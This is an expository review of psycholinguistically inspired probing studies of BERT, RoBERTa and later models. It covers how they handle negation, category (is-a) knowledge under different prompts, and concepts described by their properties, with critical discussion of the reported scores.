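Psychologists have two common measures of how strongly a reader expects a word, and they sometimes give conflicting results. Ettinger built tests for BERT from experiments where the two measures conflicted.

Cloze probability measures how expected a word is by the share of people who fill a gap in a sentence with it. People can take their time over the task, so they can use everything in the sentence. The N400 is an electrical response that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is stronger for less expected words. In 1983 Ira Fischler and colleagues studied the N400 with sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird". In affirmative sentences, the N400 was weaker for true endings than for false ones. In negated sentences, it was still weaker for "bird" than for "tree",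 although "bird" makes the sentence false. People understand "not", so this fast response seems to leave out something that they grasp with slower thought.

These experiments were useful to Ettinger because their sentences come in closely matched versions, and a good prediction depends on one known piece of information, such as the word "not". If the brain's first response misses that information, a model that relies on easy cues may well miss it too. Ettinger wasn't asking whether BERT works like a brain.

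Fischler's materials supplied 18 subject nouns and 9 category nouns. Each subject appears in an affirmative and a negated sentence. Each sentence can end with the right category or a wrong one, which makes 72 items. Ettinger added 64 items from a later study and named the whole set NEG-136.

Accuracy at k is how often the expected word is among the k words in the whole vocabulary that the model rates most probable. Sensitivity is how often the model gives a good ending a higher probability than a bad one. Ettinger measured accuracy only on the affirmative sentences, because "A robin is not a ___" has thousands of true endings.

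### Affirmative sentences

The right category was the top completion for 38.9% of the affirmative sentences with the smaller BERT and 44.4% with the larger. Both models had it in their top five for every affirmative sentence. Whenever the top completion was wrong, it repeated the subject of the sentence. Removing repetitions wouldn't have fixed all of these errors, since the larger BERT's next completion for "daisy" was "rose".

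In the sensitivity test, both models gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in all 18 sentences. When Ettinger also required the difference to exceed .01, only the smaller BERT fell short, on one item.

This is strong evidence of association only, because the false ending for "robin" is the unrelated word "tree". Ettinger's description of BERT as "very strong at associating nouns with hypernyms" is consistent with this limit.

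The perfect top-five score also depends on the choice of nouns. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) built two larger sets on the same pattern. For the first, they put words from the 1969 category norms into Fischler's template to make 770 sentence pairs. For the second, GPT-3 wrote 750 pairs, which they cleaned by hand. The larger BERT's top-five accuracy fell from 100% to 65.1% on the first set and 53.8% on the second. Some of the new items are hard for people too. When people completed a sample of the template sentences with one word, 58.5% of their answers matched the expected category, compared with about 40% of the best model's top completions.

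### Lipstick, mascara or bracelet

Another of Ettinger's sets, taken from a 1999 experiment by Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas, has harder alternatives. In one item, a man can't get the red color off his face after a woman kisses him, and asks her to stop wearing that ___. The expected word is "lipstick". The wrong alternatives are "mascara", from the same category, and "bracelet", from another. People chose the expected word 74% of the time on average and almost never chose either alternative, but the N400 showed some expectation of words like "mascara".

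Ettinger's CPRAG-102 set uses 34 of these contexts, with three endings each. The smaller BERT gave the expected word a higher probability than both alternatives in 73.5% of contexts, and the larger BERT did so in 79.4%. Guessing would give 33%. When the expected word had to lead by the .01 margin, the figures fell to 44.1% and 58.8%. The expected word was the top completion in 23.5% of contexts for the smaller model and 35.3% for the larger, and it was among the top five in 52.9% for both.

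To find out how BERT got these right, Ettinger altered the contexts. Shuffling the words of the first sentence cut the larger BERT's top-five accuracy from 52.9% to about 39%. Cutting the second sentence down to the two words before the gap reduced accuracy to 32.4%, and doing both reduced it to about 21%. BERT was therefore using word order and distant context, but not for every item. Many of the items it still got right contained a giveaway word, such as "touchdown" for football or "checkmate" for chess.

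This set tests whether a model can tell members of a category apart by their properties, rather than testing the is-a relation directly. BERT's mistakes suggest that it often identifies only the category. For an item describing a zoo animal with black and white stripes, the larger BERT's completions were "cat", "person", "human", "bird" and "species", which fit the general topic of animals but not the stripes.

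Accuracy on this set probably understates what the models can do. In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran Ettinger's tests on 17 models and found that many wrong answers were sensible. For instance, after "Checkmate", a sentence about what someone is getting good at can sensibly end with "this" instead of the expected "chess". Another item depends on knowing that Eeyore is a donkey, and only one of the paper's authors could complete it. The scores are also sensitive to punctuation. When Lialin and colleagues left out the full stop after the gap, BERT's accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 3%.

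### Adding "not"

When Ettinger added "not" to the simple category sentences, BERT's sensitivity score fell from 100% to 0%. Both sizes of BERT gave the false ending a higher probability than the true one in every negated sentence. The larger BERT completed "A robin is not a ___" with "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly", and the first two are false.

The 64 extra items come from a 2008 study by Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg, who wanted negated sentences that somebody might actually say. "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy" is natural, while "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad" is not. The table gives the share of sentences in which BERT preferred the true ending.

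| | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Category sentences, affirmative | 100% | 100% |
| Category sentences, negated | 0% | 0% |
| Natural sentences, affirmative | 62.5% | 75% |
| Natural sentences, negated | 87.5% | 100% |
| Less natural sentences, affirmative | 75% | 75% |
| Less natural sentences, negated | 0% | 0% |

BERT handled negation well in natural sentences and failed completely in the others. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself made the difference and suggests that BERT's training data contained more statements like the natural ones. Even the success with natural sentences was limited, because the larger BERT's top five completions for quitting "isn't very ___" included both "easy" and "difficult", and so did its top five without the negation.

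RoBERTa scores better on negated category sentences, but a model unaffected by "not" could get the same result. Lialin and colleagues report that RoBERTa preferred the true ending in 33.3% of the negated sentences. Its score on the affirmative sentences was 66.7%. Each pair of sentences uses the same two endings, so a model unaffected by "not" gets exactly one sentence in each pair right, and its two scores add up to 100%, as RoBERTa's do. The scoring may also be faulty. On the lipstick set, the larger RoBERTa had the expected word in its top five 82.4% of the time, yet rated it above the two alternatives only 29.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Looking up words without their leading space could produce numbers like these, though nobody seems to have checked.

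As further evidence, Lialin and colleagues report that "not" changed the larger RoBERTa's predictions in 33% of cases. Shivagunde and colleagues used a similar measure on their larger sets and found that "not" changed the larger BERT's top completion in 53.5% of the template pairs and 40.3% of the GPT-3 pairs. They take this as a sign that earlier work underestimated BERT's sensitivity to negation. But a changed answer can still be wrong. When Ettinger added "not" to the sentence about a robin, the larger BERT's top completion changed from "bird" to "robin", which would count as a success on this measure.

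### Negated facts and misleading words

Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested negation on a much larger scale in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They started from LAMA, a collection of facts written as sentences with gaps, and inserted "not" or a similar word to make 42,867 negated prompts. They compared each model's ranking of words with and without the negation. For the larger BERT, the average correlation between the two rankings was above .84 on most parts of the collection.

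Any two sentences might produce highly correlated rankings of the whole vocabulary, since most words fit neither one. Kassner and Schütze checked this by comparing the rankings for prompts about different subjects, such as Einstein's birthplace and Newton's. Changing the subject usually altered BERT's rankings more than adding "not" did. But on the commonsense prompts, which include sentences about categories, the larger BERT gave the same top completion with and without the negation only 31.3% of the time.

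Their second experiment put a misleading word in front of the prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They call such a word a misprime, and they used only prompts that the larger BERT had completed correctly. The effect on a category sentence was larger than the effect of negation (the percentages are approximate conversions from log probabilities):

| Prompt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
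| A beagle is a type of ___ | dog, 90% | animal, 2% | pigeon, 2% |
| A beagle is not a type of ___ | dog, 82% | horse, 2% | animal, 2% |
| Pigeon? A beagle is a type of ___ | dog, 27% | pigeon, 25% | bird, 11% |

The most damaging misprimes were wrong answers that BERT already ranked high. They made it fail on 82.9% of the commonsense prompts it had previously got right, and on 70.6% even when 20 neutral sentences, such as "Good to know", separated the misprime from the prompt. Random misprimes made BERT fail 52.1% of the time on the commonsense prompts, so Kassner and Schütze's statement that they often did little harm is true of many of the encyclopedic facts but not of the commonsense prompts.

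Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT may be matching the prompt to similar text more than recalling facts. This makes the completion "dog" weaker evidence that BERT knows what a beagle is, since putting the word "pigeon" before the prompt shouldn't change the answer. However, a one-word question before a statement is odd English, and text that mentions a word once is more likely to mention it again. Kassner and Schütze assume, plausibly, that people would ignore the misprime, but they didn't test this.

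### Sentences that supply their own facts

In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argue that errors on these tests are wrongly blamed on negation. Someone looking at an ostrich could sensibly say "Birds cannot fly". People read the sentence as a general claim about birds because they imagine a setting like a biology class, and a model may fail to do that even if it can process "not". Gubelmann and Handschuh therefore wrote prompts that supply the setting, such as "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___". The first sentence rules out "sail", so the model needs no knowledge about the world. A version of the larger RoBERTa that they had trained further on negated sentences repeated the excluded verb in about 8% of cases, compared with about 52% when the first sentence was affirmative.

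Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, found flaws in this design. The affirmative and negated prompts differed in more than the negation, and small words strongly affected the results. With "really does like to" in the second sentence, the larger BERT repeated the excluded verb 96.3% of the time. Also, if a model doesn't repeat the verb after the affirmative sentence, its failure to repeat it after the negated one can't be attributed to the negation.

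Kletz and colleagues fixed both problems. They used one pattern, "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___", and, for each model, kept only the verbs it repeated as its top completion. They then added "not" to one or both sentences. As a control, they added "very" before "happy", which shouldn't make a difference. The figures are the share of cases in which the model stopped repeating the verb.

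| Change | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" in the first sentence | 1.2% | 16.5% | 82.8% |
| "Not" in the second sentence | 3.6% | 44.7% | 64.7% |
| "Not" in both | 1.5% | 9.7% | 43.5% |
| "Very" in the second sentence | 25.5% | 42.9% | 26.0% |

A model that understands negation should have high figures in the first two rows and low ones in the last two. The smaller BERT changed its answer more often for "very" than for "not". In the second sentence, "very" had almost the same effect on the larger BERT as "not", so that result is not good evidence of sensitivity to negation. Only the larger RoBERTa shows roughly the right pattern, and it still gave the forbidden verb in 17% to 35% of cases.

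### Results from 2025 and 2026

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, improved how BERT and RoBERTa handle negation by training them further on two new tasks. In one, the model is given a sentence and predicts whether the next one will contain a negation. In the other, it predicts whether a second sentence really followed the first or is a version with the negation added or removed. Rezaei and Blanco tested the models on CondaQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer depends on a negation. The larger BERT's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.9%. The share of questions it answered correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions rose from 3.6% to 11.1%.

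*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) extended the first task to more than 200 expressions of negation. Training with words like "unable" and "careless" helped the larger BERT most, raising its score on CondaQA from 46.8% to 50.1%. Training with single words, mainly "not", raised it only to 48.3%. On two other benchmarks, which test whether one sentence follows from another, masked models trained on each benchmark's own examples scored above 99% on several test sets.

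Kassner and Schütze had found the same contrast when they trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negated sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of new ones. After they trained it to label sentences as true or false, it labeled every new sentence correctly. So BERT's design lets it learn negation, but filling gaps is a poor way to teach negation. The 2025 and 2026 gains on CondaQA also come from models that had further training on the test's questions, so those gains don't show that models now complete "A robin is not a ___" better.

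### Three explanations of the failure

BERT's failure on "A robin is not a ___" could mean that it has not learned the category, that it does not handle negation, or that it is predicting reasonably well what people write.

The first explanation is wrong, at least for these nouns. A model with no information about robins would choose between "bird" and "tree" more or less at random. BERT chose "bird" every time, with or without "not", so it clearly connects robins with birds. But the failure makes the correct affirmative answer weaker evidence of category knowledge, because an association between the two words is enough to explain both results. BERT might still distinguish is-a from part-of while treating "is not a" like "is a", but testing that would require prompts without negation.

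Good evidence supports the second explanation. The prompts of Kletz and colleagues involve no stored fact about robins that could outweigh the word "not", yet the smaller BERT still failed completely. The larger RoBERTa did much better, so its failure on a robin sentence could mean that a strong association outweighed the negation. Something similar happens in newer models that predict the next word. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that parts of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B process negation correctly, but attention in the late layers promotes shortcuts that lead to wrong answers. Disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy. BERT may not work the same way, but the finding shows that a model can process negation correctly and still give a wrong answer.

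The third explanation is close to Ettinger's own. BERT learned to predict words, and "not" often does little to narrow down the next one. People usually deny things that somebody might believe, so they rarely write that a robin is not a tree. The word after "is not a" therefore tends to be related to the subject, and a model that has learned this will rank "tree" low. BERT's success on the natural sentences fits this account well.

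But a good guesser would not put "robin" first after "A robin is not a", since people have little reason to write that either. And in Kassner and Schütze's artificial language, the correct negated completion was also the best prediction, yet BERT usually missed it. BERT's failure is probably best explained by combining the last two explanations, that ordinary text gives a model little reason to learn what "not" does to a category sentence and that BERT didn't learn it. Ettinger scored NEG-136 by truth and had no human completions for the negated sentences, so collecting some would be a simple way to help separate these explanations. If people complete "A robin is not a ___" with words like "penguin" or "hawk", BERT's "bird" is a bad prediction as well as a false statement.

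### What 18 sentences can establish

Eighteen sentences are enough to show a large effect. A model choosing at random between the two endings would get all 18 negated sentences wrong only about once in 260,000 attempts, so BERT's 0% isn't due to chance.

Eighteen sentences are far too few for comparing models. The scores of 38.9% and 44.4% are 7 and 8 correct answers, so the larger BERT got only one more sentence right. Shivagunde and colleagues calculated that the original set had a statistical power of 0.01, meaning a 1% chance of detecting a real difference between the two best models. Their GPT-3 set had a power of 1.00, but their template set had only 0.04 despite its 770 pairs, so adding more sentences is not always enough.

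The 18 sentences also can't support a claim about categories in general. If they were a random sample, getting all 18 right would imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 85%, but on the larger sets BERT's rate was between 54% and 65%. Fischler's team had no reason to sample categories at random, because they were studying negation and needed sentence subjects whose category every reader would recognize at once.

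## Tests on large word lists and with different prompts

Hanna and Mareček tested the smaller BERT on 863 words, nearly 50 times the number taken from Fischler's experiment. They also tried ten kinds of prompt, because a model may have learned a category but not show it in response to one particular wording. All the prompts were human-readable, and none required training.

In the table, x is the subject and x′ is a second word. P@1 here is the share of words for which the top completion was the category name in the norms.

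| Prompt | P@1 | P@1 without repeats of x | Without repeats, any WordNet hypernym accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(n) x is a ___ | 30.3% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| A(n) x is a type of ___ | 16.2% | 31.4% | 43.0% |
| a ___, such as a(n) x | 48.3% | 50.3% | 57.6% |
| My favorite ___ is a(n) x | 35.7% | 35.7% | 50.8% |
| Handwritten sentence, then "A(n) x is a ___" | 42.5% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
| Sentence from a corpus, then "A(n) x is a ___" | 29.7% | 33.6% | 40.3% |
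| A(n) x is a ___. So is a(n) x′ (same category) | 51.7% | 57.4% | 61.5% |
| A(n) x is a ___. So is a(n) x′ (similar word) | 41.2% | 47.2% | 53.1% |
| My favorite ___ is either a(n) x or a(n) x′ (similar word) | 38.5% | 38.6% | 56.5% |
| Average of three prompts | 29.8% | 38.2% | 53.0% |

The prompt "A(n) x is a type of ___" expresses the relation most plainly but performed worst. Hanna and Mareček suggest this is because such sentences are rare in BERT's training text. Replacing "type" with "kind", "category" or "sort" made no significant difference. Excluding completions that repeat the subject removes about half of the gap between this prompt and "A(n) x is a ___".

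Hanna and Mareček wrote a sentence by hand for each category, such as "A rose smells nice" for flowers. This helped, but they concede that the sentences may have contained clues. Sentences taken automatically from a corpus gave no such improvement, and BERT often filled the gap with a word that continued the story.

### Where "such as" comes from

The such-as prompt is much older than BERT. Hearst (1992) looked for phrases that signal an is-a relation in ordinary writing, in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, so that a program could collect is-a pairs without understanding the text. For example, readers who have never heard of a Bambara ndang can infer that it is a kind of bow lute from an encyclopedia sentence about "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang".

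Hearst noticed the first few patterns while reading. To find more, Hearst took a known pair, such as "England" and "country", and looked at how sentences connected the two words. The resulting list includes "x and other y", "y, including x" and "y, especially x". In 8.6 million words of an encyclopedia, the 7,067 sentences containing "such as" yielded 152 is-a relations between nouns without modifiers. Most of the published examples look right, such as penguins under "seabirds", but the program also listed "king" under "institutions". The method had little success with the part-of relation, because the phrases that express it also express other relations.

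The Wikipedia articles in BERT's training text must contain many sentences of this kind. Whenever the word before "such as" was masked, BERT was trained to predict a category from its members. The higher score for the such-as prompt may therefore come from training on this construction rather than from any difference in what BERT has learned about robins.

### Errors with the best prompts

When Hanna and Mareček checked supposed errors by hand, P@1 rose to about 66% for the such-as prompt and to 76% for "My favorite ___ is a(n) x". The such-as prompt scores higher than the other prompt against the norms, but lower when a person judges the answers.

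They also tried three prompts on a list of 1,500 words from SemEval-2018, a competition that included a task on finding hypernyms. This list is harder, with many technical terms and names of people and places. The such-as prompt often produced "few", which was among the top 15 completions for 438 of the words. "Few" isn't a category, but it fits text like "most cities, except for a few, such as Minneapolis". The favorite prompt gave "word" as the top completion for 305 words and one of four other answers for another 427, so BERT gave one of five answers for nearly half of the list. With the "type of" prompt, no completion came first for more than 37 words.

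These stock answers changed which prompt did best. On the SemEval list, "type of" had the highest mean reciprocal rank, 22.3%, and the such-as prompt had the lowest, 12.7%. But on the norms, "type of" scored lowest of all ten prompts by this measure when repeats were allowed.

With all three prompts, BERT beat the competition's untrained systems. Hanna and Mareček report that the such-as prompt also beat the best trained system on mean average precision, by 20.17 to 19.78, but the 20.17 is doubtful. They define the measure as the average of P@k for k from 1 to 15, and the prompt's P@5 was only 10.49. For the average to reach 20.17, precision would have to more than double further down the list.

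In Hanna and Mareček's tests, the prompt that states the relation plainly gets poor answers on familiar words. With "type of", BERT's completions for "mauve" included "wine", "coffee" and "grape", which can be mauve but aren't categories that mauve belongs to. The such-as prompt gets better answers, but the missing word doesn't have to be a category, so "few" is a reasonable completion. With this prompt, a correct answer might therefore be an ordinary continuation of the text, and a wrong answer doesn't show that BERT lacks the category.

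They consider the favorite prompt somewhat better evidence. People rarely write "My favorite crime is", so BERT is unlikely to have memorized "crime" from sentences like that. This is a fair argument against memorization, but BERT could still get the answer from an association between "embezzlement" and "crime" that it learned from other text.

The dilemma is partly misleading, because filling gaps in text is all a masked model does. The important question is whether its choice of word depends on category membership. A model that had learned only that writers usually put a general noun before "such as", and which words tend to occur together, would complete "a ___, such as a robin" with a general word associated with robins, most obviously "bird". The prompt "a ___, such as a wing" would help to detect this shortcut, since "bird" is a general word associated with wings but a wing isn't a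 bird. Hanna and Mareček's list can't detect it, because every word on the list names a member of the category being tested.

### Adding a second member

Prompts that name two members of a category together get the highest scores in the table. The second word helps when the first is ambiguous. For example, if the prompt pairs "orange" with "purple", "color" fits but "fruit" doesn't.

The 51.7% score (57.4% without repeats) is somewhat inflated, because Hanna and Mareček chose the second word from the category they were testing, which required knowing the answer. When they used the most similar word according to FastText, a collection of word vectors, the score was 41.2% (47.2% without repeats). That is still 8 to 11 points better than the same prompt with one member.

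Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2023), in *Seeking Clozure*, had the larger BERT find the second word itself. They call it an anchor, a term from a 2009 text-search method. To find the category of keas, they first ran 11 wordings of prompts like "such as keas and ___" and kept the five best completions as anchors. They then put each anchor into prompts like "___ such as keas and parrots" and averaged the log probabilities. In their example, BERT's answer is "fish" without the anchor and "birds" with it.

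Liu and colleagues tested anchors on six collections of word pairs, counting how often the correct hypernym was among BERT's top ten completions. Anchors improved definitional prompts such as "A kea is a ___" on five of the six. The score rose from 42.4% to 47.2% on BLESS, a set of 200 common concrete nouns, and from 60.1% to 64.3% on another set, LEDS. It fell from 46.7% to 43.3% on EVAL, which has more abstract and ambiguous words, so Liu and colleagues overstate the result by calling the improvement consistent. Anchors did not clearly improve the such-as prompts, perhaps because "such as" already makes a category likely.

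Anchors helped most with rare words and abstract categories. For "gannet", a seabird, the definitional prompts gave "computer", "net" and "network". BERT's anchors were "seal", "dolphin", "herr", "whale" and "penguin", and with them its top completion was "bird". Only one of the five is a bird, so the anchors may have worked mainly by showing that the topic was sea animals. For "excitement", BERT's completions without anchors were "thrill", "fear" and "rush", but with anchors such as "surprise" it gave "emotion".

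Liu and colleagues also counted how often BERT answered correctly with every wording in a group, such as "is a" and "is a type of". On CSLB, a set of everyday concepts, anchors raised this from 44.7% to 53.8%. In the cases that anchors fixed, about 30% of the predictions for "A(n) x is a ___" without anchors had contained another member of the same category, as in "a dog is a cat". One would expect this confusion from a model that associates words without separating is-a from other relations.

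Anchors can also select the wrong meaning. "Fan" can mean a person or an appliance, and an anchor that fits one meaning hurts when the test expects the other. On the nouns Ravichander and colleagues had used, anchors taken from WordNet raised the score for definitional prompts from 66.8% to 84.6%, but on BLESS they made almost no difference. As with the 57.4%, the gain came from giving BERT information about the answer, and Liu and colleagues present it only as an estimate of how much anchoring could help.

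### A crow and a horse

Keas and parrots are both birds, so each word on its own suggests the right answer. An anchored prompt therefore can't show whether a model works out what two things have in common or just adds up the associations of each. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) includes a task that distinguishes between these. One item is "A ferry and a floatplane are both a type of ___", with the choices "vehicle", "airplane" and "boat". "Boat" is a hypernym of "ferry" and "airplane" is a hypernym of "floatplane", but only "vehicle" is a hypernym of both.

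The test items were about food and animals. Guessing would get about 33% right, and two of the researchers averaged 85%. Without further training, the larger RoBERTa got 45% right and the larger BERT 53%. Lialin and colleagues got almost the same figures when they repeated the test. RoBERTa was far better than BERT at two other tasks in the collection, comparing people's ages and the sizes of objects, but this advantage did not carry over to categories.

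Talmor and colleagues then trained the last part of each model on items from other taxonomies, in case the models were just unused to the wording. The larger RoBERTa reached at most 56% and the larger BERT 57%. A baseline with no language-model training reached 47%, so some of the improvement came from learning the task.

Two controls tested how much the models relied on the sentence. One removed everything except the two subjects and the gap. This lowered accuracy during training by an average of 3 points for the larger RoBERTa, 15 for the larger BERT and 18 for the smaller RoBERTa. Talmor and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the models already had part of the ability. The other control replaced the key words of the sentence with nonsense such as "blah". This did not lower any model's accuracy, so any ability the models had seems not to have depended on those words.

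The errors support the same conclusion. In a typical error, a model completed "A crow and a horse are both a type of ___" with "bird". The models chose a wrong answer 80% of the time when it was closer in the hierarchy to one of the subjects than the right answer was. This is what one would expect if "crow" makes "bird" very likely and "horse" does too little to rule it out. It also suggests that anchored prompts work because both words make the same answer more likely.

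Talmor and colleagues used the wording that gave the best average score across models. They argue that success on such a task shows that a model has the skill, while failure may be due to the wording. They are right about failure, but success is less conclusive than they suggest, because the such-as prompt shows that a model can find a category name without necessarily using the relation.

### Technical terms

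The category norms contain words that nearly everyone knows. Jain and Espinosa Anke used prompts to build taxonomies of technical fields, where many terms are unfamiliar. They compared the results with those of systems built for the purpose (F-scores, best masked model):

| Field | BERT with a prompt | Earlier systems |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 24.9 | 17.3 (best competition entry) |
| Equipment | 38.3 | 27.6 (best competition entry) |
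| Science | 37.9 | 29.1 to 44.0 |
| Environment | 23.0 | 23.0 to 37.0 |

The system from *Constructing Taxonomies from Pretrained Language Models* (2020), a version of the larger RoBERTa trained on smaller taxonomies, had the lowest of the earlier scores for both science and environment. The paper acknowledges that the system generalizes poorly to large taxonomies. BERT equaled or beat the system's scores without being trained on taxonomies.

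The scores are low partly because BERT could fill each mask with only one token. In the environment taxonomy, it found about 60 of 261 links, or roughly three quarters of the 78 or so that have a single-token hypernym. But the task was easier than that fraction suggests, because BERT chose from a closed list of the taxonomy's own terms, few of which can have been single tokens.

Jain and Espinosa Anke found that "is a type of" worked much better than "is a", with average scores of 25.5 and 7.4, the opposite of Hanna and Mareček's result on the norms. "Is a" occurs 9.3 million times in BERT's training text and "is a type of" only about 14,500 times, so frequency can't explain the higher score. They attribute it to "is a" having many uses besides naming a category. Among unambiguous phrases, they found that the more frequent ones tend to do better, although "is the type of" did better than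 "is a form of", which is over ten times as common. The two studies used different words and scoring rules, so it isn't clear why their results for "type of" differ.

Peng, Chersoni and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Financial Hypernyms by Prompting Masked Language Models*, tested whether training on specialist text helps. They used 607 financial terms and a short, fixed list of categories such as bonds, options and swaps. They compared the smaller BERT with two versions of FinBERT, one that was BERT trained further on financial documents and another trained on them from scratch with its own vocabulary. The table shows how often each model ranked the right category first.

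| Prompt | BERT | BERT with further financial training | Trained only on financial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share is a ___ | 64.4% | 69.2% | 57.5% |
| Shares are ___ | 38.7% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| A share is a type of ___ | 72.3% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| A ___, such as a share | 75.1% | 82.2% | 39.9% |
| A share is a ___, so is a quota | 74.8% | 78.4% | 50.7% |

Further financial training helped with three of the five prompts, but the choice of prompt mattered far more. The same model scored 13.8% with the plural prompt and 82.2% with the such-as prompt. Part of the drop occurred because "swaps" wasn't in the vocabulary of the first two models. Peng and colleagues added it with an untrained random vector.

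The model trained only on financial text did worst on every prompt except the plural one, although its vocabulary covered more of the terms. Peng and colleagues suggest that financial documents rarely contain phrases like "is a type of" because specialists don't need definitions. Since this model differed from the others in both training text and vocabulary, the comparison can't show which difference made it do worse.

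The high scores in this study are also weaker evidence than they look, because many terms contain the name of their category. Peng and colleagues' examples include "Green Bond", which belongs under bonds, and "Index Forward", which belongs under forwards. A model could get these right by repeating the last word, and BERT often repeats the subject. "Preference Share", which belongs under stocks, is a better test because the term doesn't contain the answer.

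### More prompts and larger models

*Exploring Prompt-Based Methods for Zero-Shot Hypernym Prediction with Large Language Models* (Tikhomirov and Loukachevitch, 2024) tests 76 prompts on left-to-right models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For each noun in BLESS, a model had to rank the noun's hypernyms above other candidates, which included its parts, other members of its category and random words. This comes closer to testing knowledge of the relation than a list of category members does. The score is mean average precision, where 1 means that every hypernym ranks above every other candidate.

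With Llama 2, the best prompt was "x or some other y", which scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for "x is a type of y" and 0.44 for "x is a y". The word "other" may explain the difference. "A robin or some other hawk" implies that a robin is a hawk, so people rarely write it, whereas "a robin or some other bird" is natural. The prompts that worked best also tended to be the most reliable patterns for extracting is-a pairs from web text. This correlation did not depend much on model size, so Tikhomirov and Loukachevitch recommend choosing prompts with a small model before using a large one.

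They raised the score to 0.80 by adding other members of the same category to the prompt and by working up the hierarchy in steps. For "hornet", the first step ranked "insect" highest. The program then looked for hypernyms of "insect" and found "animal", and then "creature" from "animal". It ranked the final candidates by their average score over all the steps. The improvement is useful for building a taxonomy, but the program made the inference from hornet to insect to animal, so the higher score is not evidence that Llama 2 would make that inference unaided.

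The 0.80 came from an ungrammatical prompt of the form "x, x′ are an y that". Tikhomirov and Loukachevitch were surprised that the "an" helped. They also picked their best prompts using the same nouns they report scores on, so those scores are probably a little too high. Researchers who choose among dozens of prompts by score alone can end up with one whose success is hard to interpret as an answer to a question about categories.

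### What more words and better prompts add

With 863 words, the margin of error on each of Hanna and Mareček's scores is only about 3 points if the words count as independent, so luck doesn't explain an 18-point difference between the "such as" and "is a" prompts. But the words belong to only 25 categories, and for a claim about categories in general, that number matters more than the number of words because errors cluster by category. Even with two members from the right category in the prompt, BERT failed to produce "animal", "instrument", "relative" or "cloth". If a model can't produce "instrument", it gets every instrument on the list wrong, so testing more instruments adds little information.

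The choice of words also matters more than the number of words. The largest collection that Liu and colleagues used has over 12,000 pairs, many of them involving names of people and places. BERT had the right hypernym in its top ten predictions for only about 13% of these pairs with definitional prompts, compared with 67.5% for the everyday concepts in CSLB. Each figure depends on which words the list's compilers chose, so neither is BERT's true level of category knowledge.

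BERT completed "A(n) x is a ___" with the right category for 30.3% of the words, but could produce it for at least 48.3% with a different prompt. A poor score with one wording therefore can't show that a model hasn't learned the category. The improvement with better prompts doesn't show that the additional correct answers depend on the is-a relation, however. Testing that requires wrong answers that are closely related to the subject. The oLMpics items included such answers, and the masked models were right only about half the time.

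Training can raise scores much more than changing the prompt can, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. *Predicting Terms in IS-A Relations with Pre-trained Transformers* (Nikishina, Chernomorchenko and colleagues, 2023) tested T5, a model that writes out its answers, on the same SemEval list. T5's mean reciprocal rank was 12% with the best of many patterns like Hearst's, and 42% after training on 1,500 other words with their hypernyms. These two scores don't show whether the training taught T5 something new about categories, or whether T5 had already learned many of these categories and needed only to learn what kind of answer to give.

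## Comparisons with the answers people give

A score such as T5's 42% is hard to judge without knowing how people would do on the same words. People fell well short of 100% on Shivagunde and colleagues' category sentences, so human performance is a more realistic standard than a perfect score. But the comparison is fair only if people and models do the same task, and often they don't.

### From properties to concepts

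People leave much unsaid because they assume that others know it. Someone who mentions a bear doesn't need to add that it has teeth and claws. The linguist Ellen Prince called such beliefs "stereotypic tacit assumptions" in 1978. *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, 2020) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa had learned them. It used the CSLB norms, which record the properties that volunteers listed for 638 everyday concepts and how many people named each property.

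Weir and colleagues turned the properties into prompts with the concept missing. The first prompt for each concept gave the property people had named most often, and each later prompt added the next most often named, up to ten properties. For "A ___ has fur", the larger RoBERTa's top completions were "dog", "cat" and "fox". For "A ___ has fur, is big, and has claws", they were "cat", "bear" and "lion". With eight properties, including that the animal is brown and lives in woods, "bear" came first.

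They did this for 266 concepts, which made 2,660 prompts. They left out concepts whose names weren't single tokens in both models' vocabularies or take "an".

With one property, the larger RoBERTa had a mean reciprocal rank of .23. Scores rose steeply over the first four or five properties and more slowly after that. With all ten, the two BERT models and two RoBERTa models scored between about .5 and .85. The larger RoBERTa did better with four properties than any other model did with ten. The smaller RoBERTa did about as well as the larger BERT, which has nearly three times as many parameters.

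These scores don't translate directly into the share of correct answers. Weir and colleagues take a mean reciprocal rank above .5 to mean that the top completion is right in most cases, but a model that ranked the right word first for 40% of prompts and second for the rest would score .7.

Some of the completions counted as errors are reasonable. The buffalo's ten properties fit a cow just as well, and the larger RoBERTa's top completion was "cow". (The larger BERT's was "man", although the properties mentioned horns, grass and four legs.) For the telephone, RoBERTa ranked "phone" above "telephone".

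When the prompt listed five properties of tigers, including "is a cat", the larger RoBERTa's top completion was "tiger". When five more were added, including "is a big cat", the top completion became "cat". Every added property was true of tigers, so the additions should have made "tiger" a better answer. The most likely explanation is that repeating "cat" in the prompt made "cat" more probable in the gap, much as "pigeon" did in Kassner and Schütze's misleading prompts.

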